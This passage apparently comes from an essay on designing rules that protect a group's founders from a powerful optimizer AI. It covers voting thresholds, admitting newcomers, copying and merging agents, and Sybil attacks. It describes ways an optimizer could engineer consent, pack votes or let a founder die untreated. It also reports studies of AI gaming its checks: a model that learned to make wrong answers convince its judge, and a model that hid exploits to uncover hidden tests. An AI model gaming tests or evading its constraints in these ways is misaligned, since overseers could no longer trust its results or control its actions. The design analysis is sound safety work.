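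A designer could easily let agents both amend their rules and replicate. In *Emergence World* (2026), a simulation of an AI town, the agents start with a constitution that they can amend if 70% of all agents vote in favour. The same constitution allows agents to fork. If forks can vote, three supporters in a town of five need only two forks to reach 5 of 7, or 71%.

#### Raising the threshold against fake voters

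Some supermajority rules allow for the possibility that fake voters have already got in. Suppose a fraction s of the votes belongs to them. To ensure that most genuine voters support any change that passes, the rule can require more than this fraction of all votes:

(1 + s) / 2

Genuine voters cast 1 − s of the votes, so they can reach that level by themselves only if s is below one-third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a consistent result by Shahaf and colleagues, that genuine voters can still change the status quo when up to one-third of voters are fake.

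In the packed group of eight, the three allies are 37.5% of the voters. If they turn out to be working for the optimizer, a safe threshold would be 68.75%. All five founders together have only 62.5% of the votes, so they could not change anything under that rule, even if A, B and C came to regret the admissions.

Very high thresholds are worse in this respect. *Safe Voting* (2020) gives an example with three honest voters, two fake voters and a rule that more than 90% must vote for a change. All five would have to agree, so the fake voters can't force a change, but they can block any change the honest voters want. It would take 19 honest voters to overrule them.

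### Whether newcomers vote on later candidates

The founder in the four-year example had trouble only because the friends could vote. If newcomers had no say in later admissions, the founder could admit all five friends in year one and score 20 instead of 11.

The founder could instead ask the friends to promise not to admit anybody else. Barberà and colleagues consider a similar bargain, in which a founder admits a candidate early in return for such a promise, but they note that the candidate would want to break it once admitted. The founder doesn't need the promise if the friends have no vote.

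The cryptocurrency Ğ1 is a live example of how much newcomers' votes can matter. It pays its members a kind of basic income, so a fake member is worth money. To join, a person needs certificates from five members who know them, and each member may certify up to 100 people. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated how many fake members a group of colluders could create.

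Five colluders can issue at most 500 certificates between them, and each new member needs five. If newcomers couldn't certify anyone, the colluders could create 100 fakes. But newcomers can certify others, so after the first few fakes, each new one needs only one certificate from a colluder and four from earlier fakes. The colluders can then create 490 fakes, each with about 96 unused certificates that can go towards creating more. Isenmann puts the worst case at about 20 billion fake members in a network that had 2,590 members in April 2020.

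Real groups would do much less damage, because Ğ1 also requires each member to be within five steps of at least 80% of the well-connected members. When Isenmann simulated a simple attack on the real network by random groups of five, most groups could create about 100 fakes and a few about 1,500. The simulated strategy was inefficient, so a typical group might be able to create more than 100. The calculation also leaves out a rule that members must wait five days between issuing certificates, which would slow an attack.

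#### How a group's character changes

Newcomers with votes can also transform a group without anybody planning it. In the 2016 conference paper *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups*, Alon, Feldman and colleagues represent each member's opinion as a point on a line from 0 to 1. At each step, two random candidates appear and every member votes for the one whose opinion is closer to their own.

Suppose again that, on a scale from 0 to 10, A is at 1, B at 2, C at 3, D at 8 and E at 9. Under majority rule, the candidate closer to the median member always wins, so at first the group admits people near C. But because there is more room above 3 than below it, newcomers gradually pull the median upward. Alon and colleagues prove that, whatever the founders' opinions were, the median tends to the middle of the scale and the distribution of opinions tends to a triangle centered there. This could be slow,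 since by their rough estimate, moving the median from 3 to 4 would take about five doublings of the group, from 5 members to 160.

In this model, a consensus rule makes the group less uniform. All five founders prefer the same candidate only when both candidates are near the same end of the scale, so nobody between 2 and 8 can join. Each new extreme member further narrows the range of candidates who can join, and eventually the group admits only people very close to 0 or 10.

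Giving a founder a veto can also backfire. Alon and colleagues model a group whose founder sits at 10 on a scale of opinions from 0 to 10. The group considers two candidates at a time and can admit only the one closer to the founder, provided enough members prefer that candidate too. If more than half must agree, newcomers get closer and closer to 0. This happens because most members prefer the higher of two candidates mainly when both are low, and each low newcomer makes the next one easier to admit. If only a quarter must agree, the group settles into a spread of opinions that peaks at about 8.4. The founder's veto therefore works better when fewer of the other members have to agree.

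These results depend on candidates arriving at random, but an optimizer could choose both candidates in each vote. If it repeatedly offered the five founders a choice between candidates at 9 and 10, majority rule would admit the one at 9 each time, and after four admissions the median would move from 3 to 9. Letting voters reject both candidates would stop this. It would also weaken the case against consensus, since moderates could then get in if everybody merely found them acceptable.

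A designer might instead fix the number of voting seats, so that newcomers replace members rather than dilute their votes. In Alon and colleagues' model of such groups, an adversary chooses both the challenger and the member whose seat is at risk. Suppose five members are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line with no ends, and a challenger needs the support of at least half of the other four. A challenger at 6 can replace the member at 1, because the members at 4 and 5 prefer the challenger, who is closer to them. The adversary can repeat this indefinitely, and after five replacements none of the original members is left.

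Requiring three of the other four votes keeps the median from ever drifting past 13. If all four must agree, every new member will be between −3 and 9. In larger groups, a threshold above three-quarters can make a member impossible to replace. This happens when the rest of the group forms two distant clusters with that member between them, since neither cluster will accept a challenger from the other's side. A founder could use this to hold a permanent seat, but only while the others stay divided in this way.

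### What newcomers receive

A newcomer could receive a non-interference right alone, or a share as well. A new share reduces every founder's portion, but the designer can avoid this by taking it out of the sponsor's share. D's family could give the son-in-law part of its own fifth, and A, B, C and E would lose nothing. A, B and C would also gain nothing by packing the group with allies, since they and their allies would still have 60% in total. The other founders should still have to approve the transfer, because otherwise a founder could sell its vote to an agent that the optimizer controls.

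New American states get full membership immediately. Congress admitted Vermont and Kentucky on equal terms with the original thirteen states, and later acts of admission declared each new state to be "on an equal footing" with them, according to the Heritage Foundation. Gouverneur Morris, who helped draft the Constitution, and others contended that Congress could impose unequal terms. The 127-state proposal depends on equal footing.

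The American territories have a lesser membership. *Democracy's Forgotten Possessions*, a law review note, explains that they have no voting representative in Congress and no inherent right to govern themselves, and that Congress can give them less federal aid if it has a rational basis. The note argues that they must be granted statehood. Puerto Rico has been in this position since 1898. A designer who admits newcomers without votes, and lets existing voters decide whether to promote them later, should expect some to wait as long.

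Under a protective rule, a newcomer without a vote is still much better off than a territory with no rights against its government, because the optimizer may not kill or alter any covered agent. But the newcomer can't defend itself if the voters allocate resources unfairly.

### Four ways to protect the founders

A group can admit newcomers with shares and still limit packing in several ways. The table shows what happens under each one when A, B and C try to bring in three allies.

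| Arrangement | Votes of A, B, C and any allies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, equal shares | 75% | Packing |
| Unanimity of all voters | 60% | One voter blocks everybody |
| A veto for each founder | 60% | The founders die |
| No vote for the first 20 years | 60%, then 75% | The allies wait |
| 80% of votes reserved for founders' lines | 68% | Newcomers stay a minority forever |

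A theoretical argument supports unanimity if founders are free to leave. *Stability and voting by committees with exit* (2004) identifies which admission rules give founders no reason to misstate their preferences, cause no founder to quit, and give the founders full control over which candidates join. If each founder's opinion of one candidate doesn't depend on the other candidates, unanimity is the only such rule.

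*On exiting after voting* (Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of how admitting a newcomer can drive out a founder. Three members all prefer belonging to their society to leaving it. Member 3 very much wants to admit a candidate whom the others dislike. Once the candidate is in, members 1 and 2 would both rather leave than stay, but either would stay if the other left. One of them therefore leaves, and nobody can predict which. An optimizer could use an obnoxious newcomer in this way to remove a voter. A founder who gives up its vote should at least keep its non-interference right.

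Unanimity also restrains whoever chooses the candidates, because a proposer who needs every vote has to offer something that everyone will accept. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2007) argues that voters are often better off with unanimity when the proposer has interests of their own. Earlier research had found unanimity the worst voting rule because it wastes information, which the paper argues is true when the proposal is fixed.

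Requiring unanimous consent can lead to deadlock, and the risk rises as the group grows. Suppose each voter independently accepts a good candidate with probability 0.95. Five voters all agree 77% of the time, fifty agree 8% of the time, and a hundred agree less than 1% of the time. A single voter can also demand something in return for consent. For example, C might refuse to admit D's son-in-law unless D hands over some resources.

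A founder veto limits the number of people who can block an admission, because newcomers don't get one. But its effect changes when founders die. If admission requires that no founder objects, nobody can object after the last founder's death, and the remaining voters can pack the list. An optimizer that wanted this would have a reason to let the last founder's illness go untreated. If admission requires a founder's approval, no outsider can join after that death. If some founders are human and A is software, A may eventually be the only one left with a veto. Passing each veto to the founder's line, whose members decide by majority vote, would avoid most of this. Lines can die out too, so the designer also has to specify what happens after the last one does.

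Delaying newcomers' votes gives the others time to learn what a newcomer is like. Some distrust of this kind is hard to avoid when new identities are easy to create. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Friedman and Resnick which found that communities must then distrust newcomers, even though this disadvantages honest ones, unless nobody can replace an old identity with a new one. But a delay is a weak defence against agents that don't age. Three obedient programs can behave impeccably for twenty years and then vote as the optimizer wishes. A much longer delay, such as a thousand years, would be safer but would prevent any human newcomer from ever voting.

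Reserving 80% of the votes for the founders' lines is the only arrangement here that admits any number of voting newcomers without letting A, B and C pack the list. A, B and C have 48% of the votes, and even if every newcomer supports them they reach only 68%. At a three-quarters threshold, the reserve must exceed 62.5% to prevent packing. The main drawback of the reserve is that it is unfair. A million newcomers would divide 20% of the votes while five families kept the rest, and people might revolt against that.

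Extinct lines are also a problem here. If the lines of D and E die out and the others inherit their votes, the lines of A, B and C have 80% and can amend the rule without any newcomer's support. If the rule holds those votes in reserve but still counts them in the total, only 68% remain in use and no amendment can ever pass. Newcomers could inherit the votes instead, but the survivors could then pack a vote with only some of the newcomers. A sunset clause that gradually releases the reserved votes over a few centuries might be fairer than any of these, although a patient optimizer would know from the schedule when to act.

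Founders might want to use expulsion to correct bad admissions. In *Voting for voters*, Shalev, Granot and Maschler (2003) study a version of the earlier model that requires unanimity and allows expulsion. They prove that, with one round of play, founders would prefer to vote on expulsions before admissions. Under a protective rule, expulsion could at most end a newcomer's share, because if it also ended the newcomer's right to non-interference, the optimizer would only need to make the newcomer unpopular before killing it.

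### Engineered consent

All these thresholds count votes without asking where the votes came from. An optimizer can influence both the candidates and the voters.

Requiring unanimous consent from five founders protects them much less when an optimizer can propose many candidates. Suppose the optimizer designs candidates to appeal to the founders, and each founder accepts a given candidate with probability 0.3. If these decisions are independent, a candidate gets all five votes only 0.24% of the time. But if the optimizer proposes 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one wins unanimous support is about 91%.

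The optimizer can also influence how the founders vote. If it raises each founder's probability of accepting a candidate to 0.9, that candidate gets unanimous support 59% of the time. It may be able to win every founder's sincere consent without lying. For example, it could arrange for the candidate to rescue C from drowning, keep E lonely until the candidate offers friendship, and tell B only true things about the candidate's virtues.

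Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that an admission is legitimate, just as consent isn't enough in a merger or among mass-produced minds. The designer also has to look at how the agreement came about. One fairly clear condition is that only covered agents may propose candidates, and only a few a year. That would prevent the thousand attempts, though some good candidates would have to wait. The rule can also forbid the optimizer to campaign for or against anybody, and deny a vote to any candidate whose creation the optimizer caused or encouraged.

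Checking a digital candidate's origins may require looking inside it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to audit private hardware that could be adapted for this. A digital inspector gets full access, reports only whether it found a violation, and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone can check how it works. Such an inspector could look for hidden loyalty to the optimizer without revealing the candidate's private thoughts to the founders. Because the inspection is itself an intrusion, the candidate would have to agree to it. The optimizer should not be allowed to build the inspector.

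This wouldn't detect an ordinary human whom the optimizer had spent years befriending, or founders whose tastes it had shaped since childhood. If the optimizer runs much of the world, no candidate or voter will be free of its influence, so a rule that requires perfectly independent consent would admit nobody. It seems more practical to accept some manipulated admissions and limit what they can do, by taking newcomers' shares from their sponsors or from a small reserved pool.

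### The outsider's claim

An optimizer may also gain when the founders refuse a candidate. If outsiders are protected only once admitted, a refusal leaves the son-in-law unprotected. The optimizer could spread a rumour about him, wait for one founder to vote against him and then kill him without breaking the rule. Under unanimity, he stays unprotected 23% of the time even if each founder would accept him with probability 0.95.

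Declining to share power with someone is very different from allowing their death. Bostrom and Shulman note that parents owe their own child something because of their relationship, on top of what they owe it because of its moral status. They owe a stranger's child only what its moral status requires. Similarly, belonging to the group may be a good reason to give someone a share of power, but outsiders still have a claim not to be killed.

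Relationships can strengthen that claim. Bostrom and Shulman cite Mary Anne Warren's view that a being with limited capacities can have a higher moral status because of its relationships with others. This might help a pet or a simple artificial companion that matters to a founder, but not an outsider whom no founder has met. Requiring consent also tends to leave out friendless outsiders, who may need protection most, because the covered agents are most likely to admit those who are useful or dear to them.

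There are reasons not to fully protect every outsider. Somebody must decide which things count as agents, since the rule can't cover every insect. Some outsiders may also be dangerous. If an invading army had full non-interference rights, the optimizer could do little to defend the founders. An exception for self-defence would be sensible, but it shouldn't apply to fights the optimizer started, since the optimizer could provoke an outsider into attacking.

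The designer can at least use a much lower threshold for rights than for shares. One-vote admission works badly for shares but suits non-interference rights, because protecting another agent doesn't weaken D's or E's protection. D alone could then protect the son-in-law. If each of five founders would independently sponsor an outsider with probability 0.3, at least one would do so 83% of the time. The most likely abuse is that A sponsors many agents to obstruct the optimizer's work, which would be a nuisance but not usually a disaster.

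For outsiders who have no sponsor, the rule could forbid the optimizer to harm any apparent agent until the voters have considered its case. If they refuse to admit it, it could receive no share but keep that protection. This brings back part of a tracking rule, because the optimizer has to judge what looks like an agent, and it could disable an outsider until the outsider no longer looked like one. But the agents on the list would keep their places whatever the optimizer decided, so its mistakes would affect only outsiders, who would otherwise have had no protection.

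## Testing the complete rule

Each part of a hybrid rule can look sound on its own and still work badly with the rest. As a test, suppose the following happens to the five founders over a century. A makes nine copies of itself, so ten instances of A exist. B and C merge into a single agent, BC. D has a child. The covered agents admit a newcomer, N. E dies and leaves no successor. Fourteen agents are then alive.

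| | Strict snapshot | Tracking rule, equal shares | Hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Votes of A's line | 50% | 71.4% | 20% |
| Votes of BC | Not covered | 7.1% | 40% |
| Votes of D and D's child | 50%, all D's | 14.3% | 20% |
| Votes of N | Not covered | 7.1% | 20% |

A strict snapshot covers only the original A and D, because nobody else alive was on the list at the start. The optimizer may kill the other twelve, including BC, which is all that remains of two founders.

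The tracking rule covers everyone, and would have covered N before anybody admitted it. But it gives A's line 10 of the 14 votes.

The hybrid rule in the table divides A's share among A's instances and D's share between D and the child. BC holds the shares of both B and C, N receives one new share, and E's share lapses. That leaves five shares, and A's line has one of them.

A's line ends with 20% of the vote, as it began, partly by luck. N's admission reduced the line's vote to 16.7%, and E's death restored it to 20%. If N's share had come out of D's, only four shares would remain, and BC would hold half of all votes. The hybrid rule stops A from gaining votes by copying itself, but it doesn't prevent power from becoming concentrated.

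### Failures that appear when rules combine

Combining copying with an allowance for children can give one founder's line a majority. Suppose copies divide a founder's share, and each agent may have one child who receives a new share. Copying alone adds nothing to A's total, and if all five founders have one child each, every line still has a fifth of the votes. But if A copies itself until there are ten instances, each instance can have a child. The instances hold one share between them and the children hold ten, so if the other founders have no children, A's line has 11 of 15 shares, or 73%. The copy-and-merge loop and packing also use one permitted step to get around the limit on another.

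The same mistake can occur in rules that don't mention shares. Suppose every covered agent may propose three newcomers a year. This stops the optimizer from proposing thousands itself, but an unauthorised copy of B is also a covered agent. If the optimizer makes 1,000 copies of B that agree with it, they can propose 3,000 newcomers a year. Any allowance that matters should therefore belong to a line and be divided among its members.

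Rules for succession can also conflict. Suppose C instructs that a backup should take C's share if C is unconscious for a year, and C wakes after eighteen months. The backup holds the share under C's instructions, but C can claim it under the guarantee that an original keeps its status. Honouring both claims would give C's line two shares, while rejecting the later one would leave C without a vote even after recovering. The instructions need to specify in advance that the share returns to C if C wakes.

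### Three tests for a full rule

A full rule should pass at least three tests:

1. No line gains a larger portion of the shares by copying, merging or having children.
2. Equivalent sequences of events give the same result.
3. No act by the optimizer ends or weakens an agent's protection.

The designer has to apply the first test to sequences as well as single events, and even short ones can reveal problems. If A copies itself once and each instance then has a child with a new share, A's line already has 3 of 7 shares, more than the 2 of 6 it could have reached without copying. A computer could check every sequence of a few events before the system starts.

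Two sequences are equivalent if they end with the same agents, related to the founders in the same ways. Snapshot and tracking rules give equivalent sequences the same shares because they ignore the order of events, but a hybrid rule may not. In the example, each event changes the holdings only of the agents involved, so all 120 possible orders of the five events give the same shares. But suppose the other voters divide E's share equally when E dies, instead of letting it lapse. If B and C have already merged, the final shares depend on whether N joins before or after E dies.

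| Order | A's line | BC | D's line | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E dies, then N joins | 22.2% | 38.9% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| N joins, then E dies | 20.8% | 37.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% |

N would therefore want to join before E dies, and A would want to delay N's admission. B and C would also do better to merge after E dies, since they would then inherit as two voters instead of one. An optimizer that can influence when any of these events happens can move votes between agents.

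The test should apply to each line's total share, because dividing shares by branch makes the shares within a line depend on the order of copying. If A makes two copies at once and divides its share equally, each of the three instances has a third. If A instead makes one copy, which later copies itself, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter.

The third test applies to every covered agent and every act by the optimizer. If the agent survives the act, its non-interference right must be as strong as before. If it doesn't survive, the act must count as a violation unless the agent itself consented. A strict snapshot fails this test because the optimizer can persuade B and C to merge and then kill BC. The tracking rule fails because the optimizer can alter an agent until it no longer fits the description. A hybrid rule passes only if it includes the repairs against the four attacks on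 the closest-continuer test.

Even then, the test covers only acts, not omissions. If the optimizer withheld a cure and E died, the rule as stated would permit it, even though E's death would make everyone else's votes more valuable. The designer could add a duty to treat founders who want treatment. This would make a death like E's harder to arrange, but it would also give the optimizer a reason to involve itself in founders' medical care.

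### Why identical agents cannot always have equal shares

The first test conflicts with a principle that many people find attractive, that agents with the same present qualities should have equal shares. The proof needs only two agents. Suppose A and B are identical and divide everything between them. Equal treatment gives each of them ½. A then makes an exact copy, A′. There are now three identical agents, and equal treatment gives each of them ⅓, so:

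A + A′ = ⅔ > ½

A has gained by copying. With n instances, A's line would hold n/(n + 1) of the total, a share that approaches 1 as n grows. Cheng and Friedman's theorem about reputation systems is related to this argument but more general.

The proof assumes that the shares always add up to the whole amount, so a designer could avoid its conclusion by leaving some resources unused. If A has n instances and its line may not exceed ½, each instance gets at most 1/(2n), and equal treatment then limits B to 1/(2n) as well. With ten instances, B drops from 50% to 5% and 45% goes unused. This technically satisfies both requirements, but it lets A cut B's share to almost nothing by adding instances. It doesn't help with votes, because only the votes cast affect the outcome, and A's line would still outvote B ten to one.

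A hybrid rule gives up equal shares. After A copies itself once, B has ½ and the copy has ¼, even though nobody could tell them apart by examining them. The copy can reasonably complain about its smaller share, but its right to non-interference is as full as B's.

Research on bankruptcy helps explain why dividing by history works. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, characterise the division rules under which no group can gain by reallocating its members' characteristics, such as the debts they are owed. Suppose a failed firm has 90 left and owes 90 to each of A and B. If every creditor gets the same amount, A can move half its claim to a subsidiary, and the two together collect 60 instead of 45. If each creditor is paid in proportion to its claim, A and its subsidiary still collect a total of 45.

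A founding share resembles a debt, because A can pass part of it to a copy but can't create more of it. By contrast, copying A doubles its memories and intelligence, so a rule that gave out votes in proportion to either would fail the first test.

### Who applies the rule

These tests assume that somebody has classified each event correctly. The optimizer is a bad choice for that job because it gains when a founder's successor fails a test or when its own creation passes one. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad said he mainly intended to build the AI system's picture of the world "with humans in the loop", and that identifying who has a boundary might be a layer of interpretation on top. People would then have some control over the system's categories, though they could not check every event in a population that copies itself quickly.

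A central register is hard to avoid. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* recounts John Douceur's finding that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent attacks by fake ones except under unrealistic assumptions. But an attacker would have to compromise only that one register. A designer could keep several copies under different people's control and require the copies to agree before anyone loses a share.

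For some artificial agents, the registrar may not know what to register. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses whether a language model can have a single mind that spans the many conversations and data centres in which it runs at the same time, and whether a mind always lasts through even one conversation. It adds that models might host several kinds of mind. Arbel and colleagues point out that people can inspect a model's weights without understanding them, so they have to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its behaviour. An optimizer training a candidate can control that behaviour.

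#### How a learned judge can be fooled

A designer might train an AI model to judge whether a candidate is close enough to a founder. Recent evidence shows how badly such a judge can fail when another system is trained to get its approval. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small language model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those judgments. The set-up suppressed the model's written reasoning, so most answers were wrong.

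| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |

The model had learned to make its mistakes more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's overestimate didn't grow. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree helped only a little, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

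The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when the procedure made it commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging.

These were small models, and Zhou found a much smaller effect when the model was usually right. When the model wrote out its reasoning and was 84% accurate, the gap between acceptance and correctness was about 9 percentage points. An identity judge facing an optimizer would be closer to the case where the effect is large, because most of the candidates it saw might be false.

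A designer could adapt Zhou's remedy by having the judge use A's sealed records to predict how A would respond to a set of new situations, and then compare the candidate's responses with those predictions. This would be less reliable than in mathematics, where a problem has one correct answer. The real A may have changed in ways the judge can't predict from the records, so the method would reject some genuine successors. Such errors may be acceptable when deciding who inherits a vote, but not when deciding whom the optimizer may kill.

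Keeping the situations secret would help only if the optimizer couldn't find them. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR was estimating how long a task, measured in human working hours, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours if such cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. A score for closeness could become just as hard to interpret once the optimizer interfered with the test.

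#### Limiting the damage from errors

Even a fairly accurate judge would be unsafe if the optimizer could try again and again. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of false candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Repeated testing is just as dangerous for genuine agents. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of them at each annual examination, a founder has only a 37% chance of passing every examination for a century. The system should therefore never re-examine agents already on the list. It should use a judge only when someone claims a new place or inherits a share, and it should limit how often anyone can submit a claim.

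As with claims of descent, the judge should protect any candidate with a plausible claim but require strong evidence before awarding a share.

Recording an event as it happens is also better than reconstructing it later. Passport offices face a similar problem with morphs, blended photographs that can let two people use one passport. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the threat exists where people may submit their own photographs, and agencies can reduce it significantly by ensuring that photographs are taken in a trustworthy way. Detection software has improved, but NIST treats it as a fallback for when trusted capture isn't possible. A protective rule could similarly require witnesses and a signed record whenever a founder is copied or merges with another, instead of relying on a judge to decide afterwards which agent came from which.

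### Cederborg's requirement

Even with a correct list and an honest judge, an optimizer whose goal includes hurting someone on the list may find a way to do it that violates none of the listed rights. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, traces this danger to how an AI gets its goal. When an AI combines the wishes of billions of people, one person has almost no influence over which wishes about that person it adopts. Cederborg argues that every AI designed to do what a group wants has this flaw, whichever method it uses to combine their wishes.

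Cederborg would require the AI to ignore any wish about Steve unless the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same requirement applies to wishes about anyone else. Cederborg proposed this requirement after examining the bargaining model in which a few fanatics could extract terrible concessions from everyone else. A reviewer of the essay noted that the problem could arise even among five people choosing between cake and spanking, if one of them were a sadist.

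The requirement would also help with other ways of combining wishes. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers an AI that rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread, and then maximises the sum. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. Most people rate half of them at +1 and the other half at −1. A fanatic cares only about the single outcome in which Steve suffers, and rates the rest at 0. For the fanatic's ratings to have the same variance as everyone else's, that outcome must be worth:

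1 / √(0.01 − 0.0001) ≈ 10.05

Other people each lose 2 when the outcome changes from one they like to one they dislike, so the fanatic outweighs five people who want to spare Steve. With 10,000 possible outcomes, the fanatic outweighs fifty. Under Cederborg's requirement, the fanatic's wish about Steve has no weight.

The requirement is less clear in harder cases. A fanatic might sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul, and claim that the wish expresses concern for his well-being. The designer could then require Steve's approval for anything intrusive, however kind the motive. Another fanatic might wish for a world without unbelievers and never mention Steve. Many ordinary wishes also concern several people. If D wants to live near A, and A would rather be left alone, the AI has to decide whether D's wish is about A, because if it is, A can stop the AI from considering it at all.

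Cederborg considers this kind of individual influence necessary but not sufficient for safety. It doesn't guarantee that Steve will like what the AI does, because the AI may ruin something he cares about while pursuing wishes that have nothing to do with him. But it addresses a weakness of protective lists, which constrain an optimizer's actions without changing its goals.

It also depends on such a list, because the AI has to know who counts as Steve. If A's ten instances counted as one person, one instance could approve a wish to hurt another. So each instance needs its own say over wishes about itself, just as it needs its own non-interference right. A child who doesn't exist yet can't approve anything, so for wishes about the child's future character, the AI would have to rely on concern for the child's well-being or estimate what the child would approve of. But the AI could influence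 that approval by choosing the child's character.

### Whether to stop counting individuals

A more radical objection is that a protective rule shouldn't rely on individuals at all. The commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* who called theories that count people "doomed" saw little reason to give individuals great ethical importance once minds routinely fork and merge. The commenter suggested looking for ethical theories that don't need individuals.

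Another commenter, Vladimir_M, argued that the concept may be incoherent even for ordinary humans. A brain might be many agents competing for control of one body, and the special value we place on our future selves might be an arbitrary preference that evolution gave us. A third, red75, replied that only "tomorrow I" will have today's memories, which would be a strange coincidence if identity were just a preference. red75 accepted that voting would become meaningless if agents could split at will, but saw no reason to drop the rest of ethics. Nor did red75 see why a conscious agent would matter less because it can divide.

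Replacing individuals with some other unit doesn't remove the problem. The commenter Blueberry considered counting hours of distinct experience. If Dr. Evil has lived for 300,000 hours and a clone has one hour that differs, the clone counts as 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry thought that ten trillion clones could still outweigh everyone else. They would have only ten trillion distinct hours, while 8 billion people with 300,000 hours each have 2.4 quadrillion. But the objection is correct in principle, because Dr. Evil could make more clones or keep them alive longer.

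Blueberry then suggested counting agents with the same goal as one, or giving each additional agent with that goal a tenth of the previous one's weight. Any number of clones who want to destroy the world would then have a total weight of at most:

1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9

This stops the clones, but it also penalises people for agreeing. If A, B, C and D all want peace and E wants war, the four have a total weight of 1.111 and E has 1, so E gets 47% of the influence despite being only one of five people. Blueberry expected that clones could gain more weight only by changing their goals, and would then stop pursuing the same evil end. But they might need to change only something trivial, such as which city to destroy first.

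The objection applies to rules that recount their members. A hybrid rule avoids much of it by counting individuals only once, to set the founding shares. Its non-interference rights never require a count, because the optimizer needs to know whether an act would destroy a covered agent, not how many there are.

Identifying the agents that the rule protects could still be very difficult. Suppose an artificial founder thinks by forking 1,000 times a second and discarding most of the results. It would create more than 31 billion forks a year. The founder could pause and store a few temporary copies, but doing so for every fork would be impractical. Protecting the whole process may make more sense than protecting every fork, much as a right not to be killed protects a human brain without preserving every pattern of activity in it. The designer and the founder would need to agree in advance where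 that process ends and a separate agent begins.
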